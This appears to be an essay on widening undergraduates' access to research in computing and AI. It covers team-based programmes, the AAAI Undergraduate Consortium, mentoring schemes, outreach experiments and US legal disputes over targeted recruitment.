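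If every student does a research project, nobody misses out because they didn't hear about it or couldn't work unpaid. But a compulsory project doesn't necessarily put students in a lab, and a professor supervising a whole class may not get to know any of them well. The working group compared practices rather than outcomes, so its comparison doesn't show whether European students from poorer families are more likely to reach a PhD.

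### Whether teams give students less

Team programmes tend to take fewer hours than a serious place in a lab. ERSP's two units of research a term come to about six hours a week, by the University of California's usual rule of three hours' work per unit. Students who work so few hours rarely get far on a project. Some students who withdrew from ERSP said they wanted more challenging research.

Most participants seem satisfied with the mentoring. In the 2021 study, 64 students at San Diego and Santa Barbara wrote about their mentors halfway through the programme and near the end. Only 9 of their 241 comments were negative overall. Complaints of too little guidance fell from 20 to 3 between the two surveys, although 21 comments mentioned too few meetings.

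Teamwork also went well for most students. Izhikevich, Ong and Alvarado (2022), in *Exploring Group Dynamics in a Group-Structured Computing Undergraduate Research Experience*, surveyed 106 students at the same two universities. Of the 84 who answered both surveys, 94% said at the end that their team worked "extremely" or "pretty" well. Students knew that programme staff would read their answers, so they may have rated their teams more favourably.

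Nineteen of the 106 mentioned feeling behind their teammates. Women mentioned this more often in teams where women were not the majority (7 of 22) than in teams where they were (3 of 33). The numbers are small, but they support the organisers' efforts to avoid putting one woman in a team of men. Most of the 19 did not mind the gap, and a few found it motivating.

The most direct comparison with one-to-one mentoring comes from chemical engineering. Wylie, Prybutok and Pozzo (2026), in *Exploring Team-Based Undergraduate Research to Expand Opportunities*, surveyed 29 current or former mentees and 11 graduate-student mentors at the University of Washington. Students whose mentor had more mentees were about as satisfied as those whose mentor had fewer, and reported learning about as much. But with only 29 students, the survey could have missed a small or moderate difference. Students on bigger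 projects reported having less say over the research direction and their methods.

One lab in the same department had 14 interested students and only four available mentors, and it took all 14 by forming three teams. The mentors found this much less work than supervising students separately, but Wylie and colleagues didn't record their hours.

Recommendation letters are the harder problem, and none of these studies examined them. ERSP tells technical mentors not to give each student a separate project, which makes it hard for a professor to say who had the idea that worked. One mentor in Washington valued one-to-one work because it made each student's growth as a researcher easier to see, and a strong letter describes that growth. If teammates apply to the same PhD programmes, their professor may also have to rank them against each other.

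Most of these students would otherwise get a recommendation letter from a lecturer who barely knows them. A professor who meets an ERSP team every week for three terms spends 15 to 30 hours with its members. ERSP's research log covers the whole team, so professors could make their letters more specific by asking each student to lead one part of the project or keep an individual record.

Some evidence suggests that team research doesn't harm students' chances of further study. Izhikevich and colleagues cite an analysis by CRA's evaluation centre in which participants in DREU and in a programme for teams of two or three were up to twice as likely to attend graduate school as other undergraduate researchers. But those programmes may have attracted students keener on graduate school, and DREU usually places students individually, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of working in a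 team.

A weaker letter also matters less because students finish ERSP early, at the end of their second year or their first year after transferring. Most still have time for a longer project before they apply for a PhD, and more than half of the respondents to the follow-up survey went on to more research. They could approach their next professor with a finished project and someone in the department to vouch for them, and that professor could then write the stronger letter.

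## The AAAI Undergraduate Consortium and the dispute over targeted outreach

ERSP gives students a first project and a professor on their own campus who knows their work. Students applying for a PhD elsewhere also benefit from knowing researchers at other universities. They can meet some at the Undergraduate Consortium, a small event at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. The consortium gives each student a mentor and a few days among people who run labs, but it doesn't place students in labs.

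The consortium's organisers try to reach underrepresented students mainly by choosing where to advertise. This is a mild form of targeted outreach, which Guillory recommended to professors and which has become legally and politically contested in the United States since 2023.

### How the consortium works

Boerkoel and Ergezer (2023) helped to run the first three rounds and describe them in *An Undergraduate Consortium for Addressing the Leaky Pipeline to Computing Research*. Each year, the organisers wrote to professors and professional groups in May, published the call in July, when many students were at REU sites, and sent a reminder in September. They contacted REU leaders, colleges with many minority students, and groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They also asked professors to encourage individual students, because students who doubt that they belong are less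 likely to apply unprompted.

Some students still learn of the consortium by luck. NTU's *Two CCDS Students Forge a Path in AI Research* (2026) describes two first-year students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore who heard of it one day before the deadline. Both wrote a two-page research proposal in time and got in. A student who had to work that evening would probably have missed the deadline.

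The application has changed considerably since the first rounds. The table compares those rounds with the AAAI (2025) call for January 2026.

| | 2020–2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students sought | Those who had contributed to an AI research project | Those more than a year from graduating, with or without research experience |
| Personal statement | Two to three pages | Two pages |
| Research document | Two-page summary of a project already done | Two-page proposal for a new project |
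| Recommendation | From an adviser with a graduate degree | Not among the required documents |
| Students accepted | 39 over three years | 22 |

At first, the consortium could help only students who already had a place in a lab and an adviser to vouch for them. Now a student can base the proposal on a class project. But a convincing proposal has to cite earlier research, explain how to test the idea and show that the work is feasible, which will be hard for a student who has never seen a research paper analyzed closely. AAAI also encourages applicants to have a mentor review the proposal, which again helps students who have one.

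In the first rounds, three reviewers scored each application, and organisers checked large disagreements for bias. Every applicant, accepted or not, received written comments. The organisers stopped sharing the scores because students fixated on them.

The consortium matches each accepted student with a mentor. In the first rounds the mentors were senior researchers, and each pair was encouraged to meet before, during and after the conference. PhD students who had recently got through admissions also gave advice, with no professors in the room. One of the Singapore students had a mentor from Yanshan University in China. The other's mentor was a research fellow at his own university, NTU. At the poster session, some researchers told him his idea wouldn't work because they had tried something similar, and they described what they were trying next.

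Some students can accept a place at an international conference only if their travel is funded. For 2023, AAAI gave priority to local students and those with "multiple marginalized identities". For 2025, AAAI (2024) promised funding to everyone accepted, and it did so again for 2026, when the conference was in Singapore. The calls don't state an amount, so students might still have had to pay part of the fare.

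The consortium appears to be continuing. AAAI (2026) lists it among the calls for participation in its February 2027 conference in Montréal.

### What 28 students reported

Boerkoel and Ergezer surveyed students in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the event. They could match both surveys for 28 of the 39 students from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 16 were women and six were first-generation students. Four were Black, and none gave their ethnicity as Hispanic alone.

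Students' answers rose significantly on 13 of 15 questions. Seven of the gains were large by the usual convention (more than 0.8 standard deviations), including those for knowing what an AI researcher's life is like, feeling part of a research community and being confident enough to contact a researcher with a question. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 15, so it doesn't explain the rise.

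The gains are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group. Students would probably feel more comfortable at conferences after attending one, with or without a mentor, and they may have answered generously because they had just received a free programme from people they liked. The two questions without a significant gain were whether students thought of themselves as researchers and whether they could prepare a competitive application to graduate school. Both are close to the consortium's main aims, though a survey of 28 students would often miss a modest improvement.

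One student from the first round had offers from several PhD programmes and gave much of the credit to the workshop and application process. Feedback on the student's written statements may have helped, but the event was in February 2020, too late for most PhD applications, which are due in December. AAAI now fixes this problem by giving priority to students more than a year from graduation.

Nineteen of the 28 belonged to at least one historically marginalised group, which the organisers took as an encouraging sign for their outreach. Most of the 19 were women, so one can infer little about race from the figure. Boerkoel and Ergezer acknowledge that students with strong support and connections in the AAAI community were still overrepresented. Data on applicants' backgrounds, which they began collecting in 2022, suggested that selection preserved the diversity of the pool and that recruitment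 was the weaker step, though the sample was small.

A follow-up several years later would be more informative than another survey in the same month. It would still not isolate the consortium's effect, because the organisers chose these students for their readiness to benefit from a mentor, and many would have gone on to a PhD anyway. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but at 13 to 22 students a year, gathering enough of them would take a decade.

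### Other AI mentoring schemes

Carnegie Mellon University's PAIR programme is cheaper and reaches students earlier. It matches undergraduates from any subject with graduate students who explain what AI research is and how to find a lab. They usually meet for about 30 minutes a month, and anyone can drop in to weekly office hours. According to its *Get Involved* page, the programme gives priority to students from underrepresented groups and may not have a mentor for everyone. The organisers have not published how many mentees later join a lab.

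Black in AI, which Guillory helped to found, works with people applying to graduate school. *Strengthening AI Diversity*, an account by the MacArthur Foundation, one of the group's funders, reports that the group's mentoring programme grew from five participants to 95 in 2019–20. One incoming cohort at Berkeley had 13 Black students, eight of whom had taken part in the group's academic programme.

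The figure of eight out of 13 doesn't measure how much the programme helped. Black in AI assisted more than 200 prospective applicants in the 2021 cycle. If 60% of Black applicants to Berkeley had taken part, about eight of the 13 would have been participants even if the programme made no difference. Berkeley had also dropped the GRE, partly because of Black in AI's efforts. Rediet Abebe, a director of Black in AI and a Berkeley professor, said that the improvements after that change were "across the board, not just for Black applicants".

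The programme has since become a free six-month course. According to Black in AI's *Emerging Leaders in AI (ELAI)* page, more than 590 people applied for 2023–24 and 127, about a fifth, got in. The organisation planned to publish the outcomes there by summer 2024, but the page doesn't include them.

The Fatima Fellowship gives students outside rich universities a chance to do research. MIT Media Lab's *Praneeth Vepakomma named Fatima Fellowship mentor* describes it as a free nine-month programme in which future PhD applicants work on a project with a PhD student or researcher, and one year's applicants came from 52 countries. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, three fellows, from India, Pakistan and Chad, built web versions of a lab's software and joined its group meetings remotely. Fellows therefore get a mentor who has watched them work for months, which the consortium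 can't provide. Baltaji (2024) announced another round for that year in *Invitation To Join the Fatima Fellowship Program 2024*.

Remote mentoring seems to satisfy people in other parts of computing. *Long-Term Mentoring for Computer Science Researchers* (2022) describes a scheme for programming-languages research with 328 mentees and 234 mentors in 41 countries. The 67 mentees who answered a survey rated their benefit at 4.12 out of 5 on average, though those who got the least from the scheme were probably the least likely to answer. Mentors guessed that mentees' benefit was only 3.51, and mentors who underestimate their usefulness may be quicker to quit.

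High rates of further study are equally hard to interpret. Burcin, Mruthyunjaya and Dolan report in *Designed for Inclusion* that 90% of the students in Carnegie Mellon's summer robotics programme apply to graduate school. But the programme exists to prepare students for graduate school, so it presumably attracts people who already want to go.

Ignite, the main programme of the nonprofit AI4ALL, is large enough for a proper test. AI4ALL's *2024-2025 Impact Report* (2026) reports that Ignite accepted 800 students in autumn 2025 and put another 600 on a waiting list. AI4ALL describes the 600 as "every bit as motivated and ready" as those it admitted. If that's true, they are a good comparison group. Tracking both groups could detect a difference of about eight percentage points in how many later do research. Choosing future students from such a pool by lottery would remove the doubt about whether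 the two groups are alike.

### Experiments with invitations

Several experiments have tested outreach, mostly outside computing, but none seems to have tested invitations to join a machine-learning lab. The experiment most similar to the consortium involved a conference on statistical methods in political science. In *Does Encouragement Matter in Improving Gender Imbalances in Technical Fields?*, Unkovic, Sen and Quinn (2016) sent two personalised emails to a random half of 3,945 graduate students, encouraging them to apply. The emails increased applications, and there were signs that women responded more strongly than men.

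The invited women who applied, however, were less likely to be accepted than women who applied without an invitation. Unkovic and colleagues traced this to supporting letters, which the invited women had asked for less often. An emailed invitation can prompt people to apply without helping them get the letters they need. REU sites that ask for recommendation letters could easily have the same problem. The consortium no longer asks for them.

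*More Women in Tech?* (Del Carpio and Guadalupe, 2022) reports on an experiment with a coding course for low-income women in Peru and Mexico. Applications roughly doubled when the invitation included a successful graduate's story, information on earnings and the promise of a network of women. Everyone in the experiment could already see that the course existed, so not knowing about it wasn't the only obstacle. However, the course trained programmers and led to a job much sooner than research does.

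Bayer, Bhanot and Lozano (2019) tested a lighter form of outreach in *Does Simple Information Provision Lead to More Diverse Classrooms?* Nine US colleges emailed incoming women and minority students about economics. Messages that described the range of people and topics in the field raised the share of these students who completed an economics course in their first term by about three percentage points, nearly a fifth of the usual rate.

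These experiments leave open whether outreach has to target particular groups. For *A Simple Nudge Increases Socioeconomic Diversity in Undergraduate Economics*, Pugatch and Schroeder (2021) sent messages about the economics major to randomly chosen students in introductory courses, whatever their background. They found that the messages raised the share of first-generation and minority students who chose the major by five percentage points, enough to reverse the gap with other students. But the messages also drew in more men and had no clear effect on women, so untargeted outreach can widen the gender gap even as it brings in more first-generation and minority students.

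Outreach by income had the largest effect. The University of Michigan wrote to high-achieving, low-income pupils in the state and promised them four years without tuition fees if they got in. Most would have qualified for similar aid anyway, but they could not have known that before applying. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) compared pupils at schools randomly chosen for the letter with pupils at other schools. The letter raised the share who applied from 26% to 68% and the share who enrolled from 12% to 27%. A lab would make a similar promise by writing "this position is paid" in its invitation, and far fewer students know what labs pay than know that universities charge tuition.

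A computing department could run its own version by listing everyone who did well in the introductory machine-learning course, emailing a random half about joining a lab, and counting how many in each half applied. If 5% normally apply and an invitation doubles that, the department would need about 430 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Several departments would probably have to pool their classes.

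### What the two sides disagree about

One argument for targeted outreach is that labs already recruit selectively. PhD students tell their friends about openings, and professors invite students from their own classes. If that news reaches some groups less often, contacting those groups directly gives them what others already have. Another argument comes from Milkman and colleagues' experiment, in which professors answered emails unequally even when the students differed only in name. A public form doesn't make up for the encouragement that some students didn't get.

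Opponents object that a person's race or sex is a poor guide to what that person lacks. The REU applications that Rorrer and colleagues studied partly support this objection, because the gap in research contacts was much larger by parents' education than by race. Invitations based on race would reach a Black professor's son and miss a White student whose parents never went to college. Some opponents also hold that treating people differently by race is wrong even when it works, an objection that doesn't depend on findings about contacts.

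Parents' education doesn't capture everything either. A professor who ignores an email because it comes from a Mei Chen or a Raj Singh may well be ignoring a student whose parents have PhDs. The kind of targeting that makes sense depends on which filter it is supposed to offset. Targeting by parental education and income addresses a lack of information or money more directly than targeting by race does, but it would do little about bias in who gets a reply.

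When the number of places is fixed, outreach also lowers the chances of students who would have applied anyway. Suppose 200 students apply for the consortium's 22 places, so each has an 11% chance. If outreach brings in another 100 who are just as good, everyone's chance falls to about 7%. Supporters would say the first 200 had an advantage because other students didn't know about the consortium. Opponents can accept that and still ask why the organisers didn't look for the extra 100 among all students who hadn't heard of it.

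Targeting can happen at several points, and the objections grow stronger the closer it comes to the decision.

| Form of targeting | Example | Who can get a place |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising through particular groups and colleges | The consortium's first rounds | Anyone |
| Encouraging particular groups in the call | The consortium in 2026 | Anyone |
| Putting particular groups first | Mentors in PAIR | Anyone, if enough mentors remain |
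| Targets or held places | A graduate traineeship | Only members of certain groups, for some places |

The programme in the last row, described by Alm et al. (2024), used diversity targets in the final stage of selection and held some places for new PhD students from underrepresented groups. Boerkoel and Ergezer wrote that the consortium's organisers did not base acceptance on identity, but the difference between the two programmes was less clear in practice. The consortium's stated audience included students from marginalised groups, reviewers read about the barriers applicants had overcome, and UMBC's notice *Special program for undergrads at AAAI 2023 in DC, Feb 7* included a promise to "prioritize undergraduates from marginalized communities".

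### From the 2023 ruling to the grant terminations

US law has long restricted programmes that exclude people by race or sex. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and Title IX bans sex discrimination in federally funded education. MIT opened two summer programmes to students of all races as early as 2003, after federal officials questioned them.

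In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions systems at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that universities could still consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life, as long as they judged the person's own qualities. The decision was about choosing among applicants and did not address whether a university may advertise more heavily to some groups. It also did not address distinctions based on sex, which courts judge by a somewhat looser constitutional standard.

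The Trump administration went further on January 21, 2025, with an executive order requiring agencies to make grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. A false certification can expose a university to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The order didn't define which programmes are illegal, so cautious university lawyers had reason to advise closing some that might have been lawful.

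NSF changed its policy on April 18, 2025, announcing that work to broaden participation in science must create opportunities for all Americans and must not favour some groups at others' expense. The same day it began terminating grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, including those on diversity, and ended more than 1,500 within a few months. Critics pointed out that a 1980 law directs NSF to encourage women and minorities in science. The administration answered that the agency can do so through programmes open to everyone.

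Courts ruled differently on the terminations. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered agencies, including NSF, to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August a judge in New York refused a similar request from a group of states. Later that month the Supreme Court, in a case about health research, sent most disputes over cancelled grants to a specialised court for claims against the government. A lab that loses a grant may therefore wait years for the money, and by then its undergraduates will have graduated.

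In July 2025 the Justice Department published guidance warning recipients of federal funds against using neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for race. Its examples included recruiting at colleges chosen mainly for their racial make-up and asking applicants about obstacles they had overcome in a way that rewards those who write about race. The department presented its detailed recommendations as non-binding, but it also enforces the law, so universities can't easily ignore its interpretation. Under that interpretation, advertising through minority-serving colleges could create legal risk, as could essay questions like ERSP's or the consortium's question about barriers.

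An executive order in August 2025 similarly directed agencies not to award new grants to programmes that use race, or intentional proxies for race, to select participants.

### Recruiting by college, income or parents' education

NSF's 2025 guidance still lets researchers try to widen participation by type of institution, location, income or career stage, provided that they don't use these to favour a race or sex indirectly. REU sites already work this way, and so does DREU, now that it has dropped its priority for diversity goals. AAAI's 2026 call encouraged women and minority students to apply, as well as anyone whose college had few resources for AI research.

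Another option is to reward what applicants have done. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Robotics Institute Summer Scholars (RISS)* page, the programme looks for students who have taught, mentored or otherwise helped others into science and technology. People of any background can meet that criterion, but volunteering takes time that a student with a job may not have.

Under the Justice Department's guidance, the reason for choosing a college matters. Choosing one because it has no machine-learning lab is unrelated to race, even if most of its students are Black. Colleges that qualify for support by the racial or ethnic makeup of their enrolment are more at risk of losing it. In September 2025 the Education Department stopped about $350 million in grants for several kinds of minority-serving institution, including Hispanic-serving ones, where at least a quarter of students must be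 Hispanic. The cut did not cover historically Black colleges, which the law defines by their history.

Courts have so far been more tolerant of such alternatives than the administration has. A selective public science school in Virginia began reserving places for the best pupils at each local middle school and counting low income in an applicant's favor. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, even though the school board had hoped it would increase diversity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

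Recruiting by parents' education would reach some of the same students as recruiting by race. Suppose a department has 1,000 students, 200 of them from underrepresented racial groups, and that 40% of those 200 and 20% of the rest are first-generation students. Outreach to all 240 first-generation students would reach 80 of the 200 students from underrepresented groups and miss the other 120. Those groups would make up 33% of the students contacted, compared with 20% of the department. The first-generation rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them.

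This approach does almost nothing for women, because daughters are as likely as sons to have parents without a degree. A department that wants more women in its labs but cannot favour them has to rely on changes that apply to everyone, such as an open application like ERSP's.

The federal McNair programme, which prepares undergraduates for PhDs through research and mentoring, shows that a research scheme can select students mainly by income and parents' education. At least two thirds of its participants must be both low-income and first-generation. Students can document their income with the financial-aid forms they have already filed, but programmes usually rely on students' own reports of their parents' education. International students, who can't get federal aid, would need another way to show that they can't afford to work unpaid.
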